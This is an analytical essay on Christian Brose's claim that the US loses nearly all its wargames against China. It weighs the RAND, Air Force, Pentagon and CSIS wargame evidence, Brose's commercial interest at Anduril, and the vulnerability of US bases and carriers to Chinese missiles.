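# Christian Brose's argument from US wargame losses to China

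## What Brose claims and how the argument runs

In *The Kill Chain* (2020), a book about American defence policy, Christian Brose wrote that the United States had "a nearly perfect record" in its wargames against China over the previous decade: "we have lost almost every single time". A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions for opposing sides in an imagined conflict, and rules, models or umpires determine the results. Until 2018, Brose was the most senior staff member of the Senate committee that oversees the US armed forces. In a passage reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *How China is positioning to neuter America's military status as top dog*, he added that the American public and most members of Congress did not know about the losses, but that they were "a well-known fact" in the Department of Defense. He argues from these losses that Chinese missiles have made American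 bases and aircraft carriers too vulnerable, and that the United States must build large numbers of cheap, AI-enabled weapons before its rivals do.

The claim appears on page xii, in an introduction titled "Playing a Losing Game". The sentence doesn't give the number of games, name any of them or define losing. This may be partly because Brose was writing for the general public rather than specialists, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain* points out. The claim still spread. David Ignatius devoted a Washington Post column to the book in May 2020, and Intelligent Aerospace (2020), a trade publication, repeated the claim.

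Brose described where the claim came from in Brookings' *The Future of High-Tech Warfare* (2020), the transcript of an online discussion of the book. Around 2017, while Congress was fighting over limits on military spending, he and other committee staff wanted senators to grasp what was at stake. David Ochmanek, a defence analyst and former Pentagon official, took part in a session on how American forces matched up against China and other strong opponents. PopMatters' *The Kill Chain*, a review, dates the briefing to 2018. Brose called it "a pretty stark dose of reality" for the senators who came. In the book, the briefer's summary is that "Blue gets its ass handed to it", a remark that covered Russia as well as China. In US wargames, Blue is usually the American side and Red its opponent. Brose said he was most shocked that Congress was unaware of a problem that specialists in the Pentagon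 already understood.

### Brose's experience and his commercial interest

Brose began as a speechwriter for Secretary of State Colin Powell and later wrote speeches for Condoleezza Rice. He advised Senator John McCain from 2009 and was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2018, while McCain chaired it. According to the *Witness Biographies* (2020) for a House hearing, in that job he managed the staff who oversaw every Department of Defense programme and policy, and led the work on four of the annual acts that authorize the department's spending.

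He left in September 2018. Two months later, Defense News reported that he would lead strategy at Anduril, a one-year-old company whose founders included Palmer Luckey, the creator of the Oculus virtual-reality business (*McCain's staff director to lead strategy for Silicon Valley tech firm Anduril*, 2018). Brose was Anduril's chief strategy officer when the book came out in April 2020. He was also named president in January 2025 (IC News, *Anduril promotes key leaders*, 2025) and held both titles in June 2026 (Stassis, *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper*, 2026).

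Brose's Senate years are the main reason to take the claim seriously. Most of the games are secret, so outsiders depend on people who have seen the results, as Brose has. The National Interest's *The Book That Reveals Why America Could Lose World War III* (2020) notes that he had access to the most sensitive intelligence on Chinese and Russian military progress. However, he talks about looking at simulations and hearing briefings, not about designing the games or playing in them. His testimony is therefore strong evidence of what the Pentagon believed, but weaker evidence on whether the games justified that belief.

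The reason for doubt is that Anduril sells what the book recommends. In Douthat (2026), *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, Brose told a New York Times columnist that the company makes sensors, drones, autonomous aircraft and weapons, and software called Lattice that runs and connects them. Anduril had just raised $5 billion from private investors. By July 2026 it was a $61 billion company, according to Popa (2026), *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*. In October, Williams (2026), *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*, reported that it also planned to make submarine components. Brose's duties include government relations and business development, according to CEPA's profile *Christian Brose*, so persuading officials is part of his job. Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10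 years* names him in an account of the "revolving door" between Congress and weapons makers.

An interest like this can shape a writer's emphasis without producing false statements. A reviewer in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* sees some of this in the book, saying that Brose amplifies the danger from a rival great power and mostly plays down misgivings about autonomous weapons. The reviewer still finds it hard to object much to those priorities.

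Brose raised the alarm in the Senate briefing before taking the Anduril job, which somewhat weakens the charge of self-interest, although the book came afterwards. A better reply is that readers can check the argument without trusting Brose. Other people have run wargames about China and published the results. Analysts with no shares in Anduril can count Chinese missiles and American aircraft shelters, and wars since 2020 have tested cheap drones in public view. The claim that the US loses "almost every single time" is the hardest to check, because outsiders cannot inspect the full list of secret games, though other officials and analysts have seen results and spoken about them.

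### How a wargame works

The players are usually military officers, officials and researchers. One team plays Blue and another plays Red. The Red team ideally includes people who know the doctrine of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Allies such as Japan may get teams of their own. A separate group runs the game.

Play often proceeds in turns. Suppose Red decides to fire forty missiles at an airbase. The rules, or a computer model behind them, set the odds that defenders shoot down each missile and the number of parked aircraft that each hit destroys. The umpires work out the result, perhaps with dice, and tell each team what it would know in a real war. Blue then has fewer aircraft for its next decision. In looser games, experienced umpires discuss the moves and decide what would probably happen.

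Wargames differ from pure computer simulations in that people make choices, and those choices can be the most informative part. In *Transcript*, Clark (2020) interviewed Brose about the book at the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, and described games that Clark and his colleagues had run in which players could use autonomous systems. The players liked overwhelming the enemy with large numbers of these systems, and liked it more when they could also send a few against command posts and long-range sensors while the enemy was busy.

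One complete play of a wargame, called an iteration, can mislead because players' choices and dice rolls vary. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham ran a game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War*. Repeating a game with changed assumptions shows which of them matter. The designers also have to decide what counts as winning. Blue can lose dozens of ships and still win if the test is whether Chinese troops hold Taiwan at the end, but the same game might count as a defeat if the test is losses of ships and lives.

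The Pentagon classifies many of its wargames because a realistic one uses the true range and accuracy of American weapons, war plans, and intelligence estimates of Chinese forces, all of which are secret. The results would also show an enemy where American forces are weakest. The public therefore hears a one-line summary such as "we lost" without the assumptions that produced it.

### The kill chain

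The book takes its title from a military term for the steps of finding a target, deciding to attack it, and striking it. Brose uses the term a little more broadly to mean, according to American University's *Book Review*, understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and taking action that achieves the objective. The action need not kill anyone, so jamming a radar would count.

One of the book's examples comes from the fighting in Ukraine in 2014. Russian forces already had a Ukrainian commander's mobile number. When he returned a call from his mother, they located the phone, and rocket artillery killed him within seconds. Rocket artillery is an old weapon, but the attack was so deadly because the Russians got the phone's location to the artillery so quickly.

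An enemy can also break a kill chain. A missile with a thousand-mile range is little use against a moving ship if the enemy has blinded the satellites tracking the ship or cut the link to the launcher. Reviewing *The Kill Chain*, Sukman (2021) writes that, for Brose, the outcome of a war with China or Russia would depend on keeping one's own kill chain working while breaking the opponent's. Brose told Clark that he organized the book around the kill chain because he was less interested in individual ships and aircraft than in how fast, and on what scale, a force could understand, decide and act.

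### The five steps

Put in order, Brose's argument runs like this.

1. **The United States loses almost all its wargames against China.** This is the claim from the book's introduction. It concerns the record of US games over roughly the decade before the book came out.

2. **The games are good evidence about a real war.** Brose moves from lost games to the warning "We could lose", which Alex Gallo, a national security commentator, picks out as the way the book frames the stakes. The move works only if the games resemble a war in the respects that would decide it, such as the accuracy of the missiles and the choices of the commanders. At Brookings, Brose leaned on the reaction of insiders: people who followed these matters in the Pentagon accepted the problem and felt some urgency about it.

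3. **The losses come from Chinese attacks on a force made of few, large, costly platforms and bases.** A platform is a vehicle that carries weapons or sensors, such as a ship or an aircraft. Brose describes today's force as small numbers of "large, exquisite, highly expensive, heavily manned" things that are hard to replace. By "exquisite" he means scarce, technically sophisticated and difficult to produce. American planners assumed that bases in Asia would be safe, that satellites would keep working, and that they would have months to assemble forces before fighting. In Brose (2020), *Testimony of Christian Brose*, he told a House task force that competitors, primarily China, were deliberately overturning such assumptions. China's means include ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles, long-range sensors, and weapons against satellites and computer networks, which in Brose's picture of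 a war's opening would hit American forces before many of them could act. Behind the vulnerable force he sees a purchasing system that rewards caution, a defence industry with too few companies, and a failure of imagination, according to Hammes (2021), reviewing *The Kill Chain*.

4. **The remedy is many cheap, networked, autonomous systems.** An autonomous weapon can carry out some or all of the kill chain without a person controlling each step. Existing drones often need a large crew on the ground. Brose wants to reverse the ratio, so that one person commands many machines, and told Clark that the opportunity was "getting mass back on our side". Commanders could afford to lose such systems, and factories could replace them. Humans would set the limits, and would delegate tasks only after testing had earned their trust. Brose would start by redirecting 5 per cent of the military budget,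 almost $40 billion, towards solving specific military problems, with companies and government laboratories competing to do it. He does not propose scrapping the carrier fleet, though at Brookings he called trading "a carrier or two" for large quantities of ground-based missiles an interesting option. He also said there that he did not know what all the right answers were. The aim is modest by American standards: to stop China from dominating Asia, without restoring the dominance the United States used to have.

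5. **Because rivals are building these systems, American restraint would hand them the advantage.** Brose told Clark that a Chinese government that distrusts its own people would be "a lot more willing to delegate" decisions to machines than the United States would. He also lowers the moral bar that might justify holding back. Hammes reports his standard: an autonomous weapon has to decide better than people do under the stress of combat, and it does not have to be perfect. Brose was still making a version of this argument in 2026.

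Steps 1 and 3 are factual. Someone with the complete records could check how often Blue lost and whether missile attacks on ships and bases were the cause. Whether a wargame is a good guide to a war is also factual, but only a war would settle it, so analysts have to judge from how the games were built.

The last two steps combine factual claims with policy choices. The claim that cheap autonomous systems would do better against China is a prediction, which trials and further games can support or undercut. Giving up a carrier to pay for them and accepting parity with China as the goal are choices about money and risk. Similarly, evidence can show what China is building, and analysts can try to forecast how much restraint would disadvantage the United States. But whether avoiding that disadvantage is worth leaving more decisions about killing to machines is a moral and political judgment.

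## What the RAND and Pentagon games found

David Ochmanek, the RAND Corporation analyst whose briefing shocked Brose, gave the same verdict in public on 7 March 2019, a year before *The Kill Chain* came out. RAND is a research organisation that often runs wargames with Pentagon money. Ochmanek was discussing games against both Russia and China on a panel at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

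According to Breaking Defense's *US ‘Gets Its Ass Handed To It’ In Wargames*, Red's attacks sank warships, burned airbases and army supply depots, and overwhelmed Blue's missile defences. Robert Work, who was deputy secretary of defence until 2017 and sat on the same panel, said that in every case he knew of the F-35 fighter "rules the sky when it's in the sky", but that Red destroys large numbers of them on the ground. Red also hacked and jammed Blue's command networks until they were, in Ochmanek's words, "suppressed, if not shattered". Blue lost because it both suffered heavy casualties and failed to stop Red from reaching its objectives, such as overrunning Taiwan or the Baltic states.

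Ochmanek thought the problem was fairly cheap to fix. Two years earlier the Air Force had asked RAND for a plan, and RAND's analysts "found it impossible to spend more than $8 billion a year". He tripled that to cover the Army and the Navy, which gives $24 billion a year, or about 3 per cent of the defence budget at the time. Most of the money would buy long-range missiles, air defences and communications that are hard to jam, all using mature technology. These purchases are much more conventional than those proposed by Brose, who would redirect almost $40 billion.

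Ochmanek is the visible link between Brose's claim and RAND. RAND's games are probably part of the record Brose had in mind, but he names no RAND study in the sentence the Washington Examiner quotes, so readers can't trace the claim to a particular report.

### Why the Gulf War approach fails

Ochmanek and Hoehn (2023) explained the losses more fully in RAND's *Inflection Point*, drawing on a decade and a half of games and analysis. They wrote that when Blue fights China with the forces the United States has or plans to buy, it "often" fails to save Taiwan. It also loses scores of modern aircraft and ships and takes thousands of casualties in the opening days.

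In RAND's *A New Approach for the U.S. Armed Forces* (2024), Ochmanek gave two reasons why the approach that beat Iraq in 1991 fails against China. The first is that the United States spent five months building up forces in Arabia before it attacked, but it might have only five days to prepare to defend Taiwan. The second is that the old approach relied on American aircraft first destroying the enemy's air defences and command posts, after which they could fly almost at will. In the China games, Blue spends days failing at that first step while China lands 100,000 people on Taiwan.

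The 2008 game Pacific Vision made this clear to Ochmanek. RAND specialists played China and Air Force staff played the United States. Within 24 hours of play, 100 American aircraft were burning on the ground at Andersen Air Force Base on Guam.

"Often" is weaker than Brose's "almost every single time", though Ochmanek has used stronger language, telling Yahoo News in 2021 that Blue "routinely" lost Taiwan games, according to The Defense Post. But he and Hoehn wrote that the results do not necessarily mean the United States would lose a war. They believe games with new tactics, bases and weapons point to a workable defence, in which Blue attacks the invasion fleet from the first hours without winning control of the air. *Crafting a Successful U.S. Force Posture Abroad* (Ochmanek and Hoehn, 2025) reported some progress at the Pentagon towards this approach, though the Pentagon had not formally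 adopted it.

### The Air Force games

Lieutenant General Clint Hinote, then the Air Force's head of strategy, described three of the service's classified games to Defense News (2021). In 2018, Blue fought with roughly the force it had at the time and lost in record time. In 2019, the Air Force tested two sets of aircraft against an invasion of Taiwan, one operating inside the contested area and the other firing from a distance. Blue lost again, but officials thought they were getting closer to the right mix.

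Hinote recalled a wargaming expert telling the service's leaders after the 2018 game never to play that scenario again, "because we know what is going to happen". The National Interest's *Can the U.S. Air Force Defend Taiwan Against China?* identifies the scenario in a bracketed note within the quotation as an attack on Taiwan. Defense News places the 2018 game in the South China Sea and calls it an easier scenario, so outsiders can't be sure where one of the best-known games was set.

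Blue did better in autumn 2020, in a two-week game with a redesigned force. It spread its aircraft across many Pacific airfields, keeping each no more than half full. Before the war it had stocked these airfields with fuel and repair equipment. Command teams of five to thirty people, carrying tablets, could take over when Red knocked out the headquarters at Pearl Harbor, which Hinote said happens almost every time. Hundreds of cheap drones tracked ships in the Taiwan Strait, and cargo planes dropped pallets of missiles.

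After seeing this, the officer playing the Chinese commander at first declined to invade, calling it "not rational". He attacked anyway because the Air Force wanted to play the game. Blue confined the Chinese troops to one area of Taiwan, which counted as a win because it prevented a total takeover. Blue lost many lives and aircraft, though Air Force losses were roughly a tenth of those in the 2018 game.

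The game's assumptions favoured Blue. Much of Blue's equipment was neither in production nor in the Air Force's plans, the services' networks worked together as intended, and Taiwan had raised its defence spending. The game is a clear exception to the record of defeats, but it doesn't show that the United States could have won in 2020 with what it had.

Accounts of the result changed as the story spread. Austin County News Online reposted an article saying that China won this game "within a very short timeframe". Defense News is the better source because its reporter interviewed Air Force officials about the outcome.

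### The joint game of October 2020

In July 2021, General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a different classified game. It tested the first version of a Joint Warfighting Concept, a plan for how all the services would fight together. "It failed miserably", he said, as reported in Defense One's *‘It Failed Miserably’* (2021). He said the Red team had studied American methods for twenty years and "just ran rings around us". An official said one of the scenarios involved a battle for Taiwan.

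As American forces had done since the 1991 Gulf War, Blue gathered its ships and aircraft so that they could support one another, and it relied on networks. Gathering them made them easy targets, and Blue lost the networks almost immediately. Hyten said the plan had no way to concentrate firepower while keeping the forces apart, "and that's why it failed" (Defense News, 2021). He was criticizing the plan, not announcing that Taiwan had fallen. He wanted the military to be ready to fight under a revised plan by 2030, using many of the ships, aircraft and weapons it already had.

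Both 2020 games took place after Brose's book came out in April, so they can't be among the defeats he counted. They are new evidence, and they point to the same cause: Blue lost when it bunched its forces and did much better when it spread them out.

### Hegseth and the Overmatch brief

Pete Hegseth makes the most sweeping version of the claim, without Brose's "nearly" and "almost". In a podcast interview quoted in Hot Air's *Is the US Military Overmatched?* (2025), he said that for "10, 12, 15" years the Pentagon had had "a perfect record in all of its war games against China", and added, "We lose every time". If he meant this literally, the Air Force's 2020 game contradicts him.

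Hegseth said this in November 2024, months before he became defence secretary, as The Washington Times (2025) noted. Newspapers have nonetheless quoted it as the word of a defence secretary. He did not name any wargame. His wording is so close to Brose's that he may have picked it up from the book, directly or at second hand, although nobody has shown that he did.

The Overmatch brief may be much better evidence. It is a classified review by the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's former internal think tank. The New York Times disclosed it in a December 2025 editorial. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the review covers weak points in US supply chains and China's ability to destroy American forces. The Independent's *Top secret US report warns American forces would be drastically outmatched* reports that even the newest American carrier often does not survive the games.

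Fred Kaplan, in Slate's *This Newspaper Editorial Should Be Making Pentagon Leaders Sweat* (2025), dates the brief to 2021, earlier than the headlines suggested, and notes that Hegseth has since eliminated the office that wrote it. The Times reported that White House officials had received it again within the past year. The brief reviews games that others had run, along with other evidence, and the public doesn't know how many games it drew on or what counted as losing. The Times editors conceded that "War games can be wrong", but also cited Hegseth's podcast remark as support.

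### How much of this is independent

Many of the other statements come from the same few people. *The Great Military Rivalry*, a Harvard paper (Allison and Glick-Unterman, 2021), has a section on wargames called "A Perfect Record", whose evidence about the games comes from Brose, Ochmanek and Work. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote only that the Pentagon's games "reportedly" show failure, in an article that CNAS (2021) republished. The Air Force's top general cited Brose's book in his own call for change in August 2020, according to Sakata's review for a Japanese air force journal, so he and Brose are not fully independent sources.

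The people with direct knowledge of the games also overlap. Pacific Vision was both a RAND and an Air Force game, and RAND's *A New Approach to Power Projection* records that Hinote gave the keynote at a RAND event on *Inflection Point*. According to Allison and Glick-Unterman, Work put the score in the Pentagon's most realistic Taiwan games at 18 to 0 against the United States, but some of those 18 could be games that Ochmanek was also describing.

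Work's account also differs on how Blue loses, though the witnesses agree that it does. He said that Blue looks good for the first five days and worse over the next five. Hinote said that Blue was losing faster and faster, and in Pacific Vision the disaster came on the first day.

That leaves Ochmanek, Work, Hinote and Hyten as informed witnesses to at least several separate defeats. Their accounts support a narrower claim than Brose's well, namely that Blue usually lost Taiwan games when it fought with existing forces in the traditional way. "Almost every single time" depends much more on Brose's word and on Work's score. Public games have also gone differently. China's invasion failed in most plays of the game by Cancian and colleagues. *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a 2022 game run by CNAS that neither side won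 quickly.

### Why a count of losses is not a probability

If Work's 18 defeats were independent draws from all the wars that might break out over Taiwan, a statistician could be fairly confident that Blue's true chance of winning was no better than about 15 per cent. With a 15 per cent chance of winning each war, Blue would lose all 18 only about one time in twenty (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05).

The games aren't independent, though. If all 18 used the same intelligence estimate of Chinese missile accuracy, and that estimate was wrong, all 18 shared the error. The players also repeat themselves. Chris Dougherty, who helped draft the 2018 National Defense Strategy, said at the 2019 panel that American planners bring a solution that is about 90 per cent the same "every single time", according to the CNAS transcript. Eighteen losses with one plan may be little more informative than three or four. Still,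 commanders might well use the same plan in a real war.

Pentagon planners concentrate on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan because it is about the hardest case, and a force that can win there can probably handle easier ones. Perry World House's *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* calls this sensible but warns that it can skew what the Pentagon buys. Losing a wargame of the hardest case also gives little guidance on how the US would do in a blockade or a smaller clash.

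Every invasion game also assumes that China invades. In the Air Force's 2020 game, the Red commander would not have invaded. In the real world, that would have been the best possible result for Blue, but a record of battles won and lost would leave it out because there would have been no battle.

The score is almost irrelevant to the purpose of some games. CNAS ran an exercise for a House committee to teach its members about deterrence. The members advised the president for Blue while two specialists on China's military played Red, according to Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick. An organiser who wants to find weaknesses will pick a clever and aggressive Red team, as the Pentagon did for Hyten's game, and such a game is arguably of little use if Red finds none.

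Exercises can also be biased in Blue's favour. Work complained that when Red destroys Blue's command networks in exercises with real troops, the organisers stop and restart with a less aggressive Red so that everyone else can train. Time is limited in such exercises, but restarting hides the weakness that Hyten's Red team exploited.

### Wargames as a sales tool

In *Wargames as Sales Tool?*, a blogger for the US Naval Institute attacked Ochmanek's 2019 remarks on different grounds, arguing that planners should use games to test courses of action, "not sell them". He recalled that enthusiasts had once used wargames to promote a fully networked fleet, and that the same sort of networks were now collapsing in RAND's games. He agreed that the weaknesses were real and thought critics had known about them for decades, but he objected to the sudden alarm, with a price tag attached, and to betting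 on any single solution.

People who publicise wargame defeats often have a motive for doing so. Hyten spoke at an industry association's launch event. The Air Force invited congressional staff to help shape its 2020 game and interpret the results, and planned to take the findings to Congress before difficult budget decisions.

A game from April 2026 is a clearer case. *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Mitchell Institute, part of the Air & Space Forces Association, gathered about 60 participants for a war set in 2035. Two Blue teams with different mixes of aircraft planned their campaigns separately, over three moves that demanded progressively more of the Air Force, according to the institute's slides (2026). The organisers concluded that the Air Force on its current path could not repel an invasion of Taiwan.

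19FortyFive explained that the rules barred both teams from relying on allies or the other American services, to isolate what the Air Force could do. That is a reasonable way to study the Air Force, but it can't show that the United States would lose, because the game left out the Navy's submarines. The institute then recommended moving money from the Army to the Air Force and Navy, according to Aviation A2Z (2026).

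Blue kept losing for the same few reasons, which is the best reply to both the statistical objection and the suspicion about motives. Missiles destroyed Blue's aircraft on the ground in Pacific Vision in 2008, in the games Work described in 2019 and in the Mitchell game in 2026. Blue's networks collapsed in RAND's games and in Hyten's. An organiser can choose a scenario that makes a favoured purchase look necessary, but it is harder to explain in this way why organisers who wanted different things, from concrete shelters to new fighters, found the same weakness.

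In a 2020 wargame, the Air Force dispersed its aircraft and commanders, whose concentration was the suspected cause of earlier defeats, and its losses fell by about 90%. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the scenario, the technology and Taiwan's defences also changed. It is still better evidence than another defeat would have been, because it suggests what the US side had been doing wrong.

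### A test against a real war

In 2014 and 2015, RAND researchers repeatedly gamed a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. According to Small Wars Journal (2016), Russian forces in the games reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 36 to 60 hours, and RAND called the findings "unambiguous". After the analyst Michael Kofman criticised the work, Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, including Ochmanek, stood by it in *In Defense of a Wargame* (2016) and argued for a permanent NATO armoured force in the region.

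Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and failed to take Kyiv. That summer nine RAND researchers who had worked on the Russia games, again including Ochmanek, met to discuss what they had got wrong. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) conceded that the real Russian army had worse equipment and training than they had expected. It ran into supply problems very early, which raises doubts about whether it could have kept up a dash to the Baltic capitals. It could not repeat on a large scale what it had done on a small scale in Syria and eastern Ukraine. It also ignored its own planning principles, because Moscow expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse.

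The researchers partly stood by the Baltic result. In their games the Russians greatly outnumbered the defenders, and each Baltic state had only about one light infantry brigade, according to the original RAND report. They had also assumed that Moscow would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO than it did for Ukraine, and they still think it would be unwise to count on Russia repeating its mistakes. This defence is fair, though they are judging their own work. Ukraine has a much bigger army than the Baltic states, so the war there tested RAND's assumptions about Russian forces but not the invasion it had gamed.

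RAND's mistakes about Russia may carry over to China, because the PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Those mistakes mostly concerned supply, training and the coordination of large forces, and China would need all three to land 100,000 troops on Taiwan under fire. These abilities are much harder to judge in peacetime than the number of aircraft parked in the open on Guam or the range of a Chinese missile. Even a big missile attack takes organisation that the PLA has never had to show in war, so the games could exaggerate the damage too. But they are better evidence that Chinese missiles would badly damage American bases than that China would take Taiwan.

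## Missile attacks on bases and carriers, and whether they decide the war

Brose blames the lost games on what China would do in the first days of a war. In his scenario, most of the American force is thousands of miles away when fighting starts. Chinese lasers, jammers and missiles knock out the satellites that American forces use to communicate, navigate and find targets. This leaves many units "deaf, dumb, and blind", as the Washington Examiner quotes him. Missiles hit American aircraft in Japan and Guam before they can take off, and the carriers steam away from China to escape missiles designed to sink them. In David Ignatius's summary, archived by News Sniffer, F-35 fighters can't reach their targets. They need tanker aircraft to refuel them in the air, and China shoots the tankers down. Reinforcements take weeks to cross the Pacific, and China attacks them all the way.

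Analysts call the weapons and sensors in this scenario anti-access capabilities, because they keep an enemy's forces out of a region or make the losses from operating there too high. In their foreword to Freymann and Halem's *Arsenal of Democracy*, Ellis and Ferguson cite the book's count of more than 3,500 conventionally armed Chinese missiles and more than 490 Chinese surveillance satellites.

Brose claims that missile attacks would do terrible damage to bases and carriers, and that this damage would lose the United States the war. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

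### Aircraft on the ground

Some Chinese missiles scatter small bombs over a wide area, so one missile can destroy several aircraft parked in the open. The chance of losing any one aircraft is roughly the share of the parking area that the bombs cover. If the bombs cover 30 hectares of a 100-hectare parking area, they destroy about 30 per cent of the aircraft. Spreading the aircraft over 200 hectares halves the loss. The United States has to crowd its aircraft together near Taiwan because it has few bases within useful range.

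A hardened shelter, a thick concrete hangar, protects an aircraft from small bombs, so China has to aim a missile with a single large warhead at each shelter. Cancian and colleagues estimate that 400 more shelters would cost $2.4 billion. That is about $6 million each, a small fraction of the price of a modern fighter. The United States and its allies built roughly 1,000 shelters in Europe, South Korea and northern Japan during the 1980s, but have built few since. In 2022, Andersen Air Force Base on Guam had none.

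Several recent studies support Brose on this point. In the Hudson Institute study *Concrete Sky*, Walton and Shugart (2025) found that the airfields American forces use are "generally unhardened and highly vulnerable to small strikes", as The Japan Times (2025) reported. One of their examples is Iwakuni, a Marine Corps air station in Japan, where China could knock out both the aircraft and the fuel. In the RAND study *Assessing Progress on Air Base Defense*, Zeigler, Phillips and colleagues (2025) concluded that the defences had not kept pace with the threat, although the weakness is well known. The Air Force also warned in its December 2024 installations plan that American air bases "can no longer be considered a sanctuary", according to Air Force Times (2024).

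China could also attack the runways. The Stimson Center, another Washington research organisation, estimated in *Cratering Effects* that missiles could close runways in Japan for at least 11.7 days and those on Guam and other Pacific islands for at least 1.7 days. Free Malaysia Today's *Report highlights vulnerability of US military airfields in Indo-Pacific* (2024) adds that the disruption could last much longer if China kept tankers from using the runways. The fighters in Brose's scenario could therefore run short of fuel even if China shot down no tankers.

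These worst cases can't all happen at once, though. Stimson's estimate assumes that China uses its missiles on runways, and those missiles can't also hit ships or shelters. But China has many missiles. Freymann and Halem calculate that it could fire 252 in a single salvo at Kadena, the big American air base on Okinawa.

### Ships with limited interceptors

Warships defend themselves partly with interceptors, missiles that destroy other missiles. Cancian and colleagues assume that one interceptor stops an incoming anti-ship missile with probability 0.70. If a ship fires two at the same missile and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so at least one works with probability 0.91.

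That sounds safe until the interceptors run out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that China fires 100 missiles at a group of ships.

- **With 200 interceptors**, the ships fire two at each missile, and about 9 missiles get through.
- **With 120 interceptors**, the ships can fire two at each of only 60 missiles. About 5 of those get through, along with all 40 of the others, for a total of about 45.

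Cutting the stock of interceptors by 40 per cent lets about five times as many missiles through. If the captains knew how many missiles were coming, they could do better by firing a single interceptor at the majority of them, which would let about 26 through. But they usually won't know whether a second wave is coming.

Missiles that get past the interceptors don't all hit. Cancian and colleagues also allow for malfunctions, misses, jamming and last-second defences, and on average only 7.4 per cent of supersonic anti-ship missiles hit their targets in the game. They admit that their figure for interceptors looks optimistic. In past attacks on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 27 per cent of missiles hit (34 of 124). Weapons also tend to do worse in war than in tests. One American air-to-air missile hit 71 per cent of the time in tests before the Vietnam War and 9 per cent in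 combat.

Even with the generous figures, the ships do badly. In one demonstration, 24 Chinese bombers fired 96 missiles at two destroyers and a cruiser. Only three hit, one on each ship, but they put all three ships out of action.

### Finding a moving carrier

A carrier is harder to hit than a runway because it moves. At 30 knots it travels about 28 kilometres in half an hour, so if China's latest sighting is half an hour old, the carrier could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. China's kill chain therefore has to be fast, and the missile has to identify the ship when it reaches the area.

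Analysts disagree about how well China could find and hit American ships at sea. A Hoover Institution chapter describes a network of sensors and long-range missiles that China designed to destroy moving American ships as far away as Guam. However, Ellis, who is a retired admiral, and Ferguson note that the US Navy has stealth techniques that could thwart Chinese searches. They say Freymann and Halem are equivocal about whether missiles have made carriers obsolete. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because the Navy's techniques are secret and China has never used these missiles in a war.

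Wargames are weaker evidence here than they look. In the game by Cancian and colleagues, the United States typically loses two carriers within about a week. Both start near Okinawa, where the United States has sent them as a show of force, and the designers say that this partly explains the losses. The result shows the danger of keeping carriers close to China before a war, but it is weaker evidence of whether China could find one hiding in the open Pacific. From there, though, the carrier's aircraft would be too far from Taiwan to help much.

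### The CSIS invasion game

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, published this game in January 2023. It remains the best public test of whether such losses decide a war. Players simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Each turn represented three and a half days, and most of the 24 iterations covered about three weeks. The designers judged each iteration by whether Taiwan kept its autonomy, regardless of losses.

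Every run of the wargame begins with a bombardment that destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. Chinese ships surround the island, and tens of thousands of troops start crossing the strait.

The designers played the base case, the set of assumptions they thought most likely, three times. In two of them, the Chinese troops ashore failed to capture a major city and ran out of supplies within ten days. In the third, they took the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it. The designers scored that play as a stalemate trending against China. They then varied the assumptions.

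| Assumptions | Results | US combat aircraft lost (average) | US ships lost (average) | Chinese ships lost (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Two decisive Chinese defeats, one stalemate trending against China | 270 | 17 | 138 |
| Pessimistic | Mostly stalemates, some Chinese defeats | 484 | 14 | 113 |
| Optimistic | Decisive Chinese defeats | 200 | 8 | 129 |

The United States lost 17 ships in the base case, including two carriers. About 90 per cent of the aircraft lost by the United States, Japan and Taiwan were destroyed on the ground.

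The pessimistic plays all assumed that one of the main American missiles couldn't hit ships at sea. Most also assumed other problems, such as a late American entry or a slow Taiwanese response. Three of the pessimistic plays ended in clear Chinese defeats. Of the stalemates, seven were trending against China and three in its favor. China never took Taipei or more than a quarter of the island.

China won only two of the 24 plays. In one, Taiwan fought alone, and Chinese tanks reached the presidential palace after ten weeks. In the other, Japan stayed neutral and refused to let American aircraft use its bases. After three weeks, the US Navy sent two carriers, 29 cruisers and destroyers, and ten submarines to relieve Taiwan, and China destroyed most of them. The designers had built this scenario, named "Ragnarok", to find out what it would take for China to win against American intervention.

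From all this, Cancian and colleagues derived four conditions for defeating an invasion:

1. Taiwan must resist vigorously.
2. The United States must join within days and with its full strength.
3. It must be able to fight from its bases in Japan.
4. It must have enough long-range anti-ship missiles that aircraft can launch.

### Why the invasion usually failed

The game's results largely match Brose's account of the damage. Chinese missiles wrecked the air bases, put the carriers out of action, and destroyed every American surface ship that approached Taiwan, but the invasion still failed in most plays.

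The main reason is that China also depended on a small number of large ships. In the game it had 96 amphibious ships, which carry troops and vehicles to a beach, and many had to anchor off Taiwan for days while they unloaded. China could land about 8,000 soldiers on the first day, compared with the 90,000 the Allies landed in Normandy in 1944. Those soldiers needed steady supplies, so the United States could defeat the invasion by sinking the ships. In the base case it sank at least 90 per cent of them.

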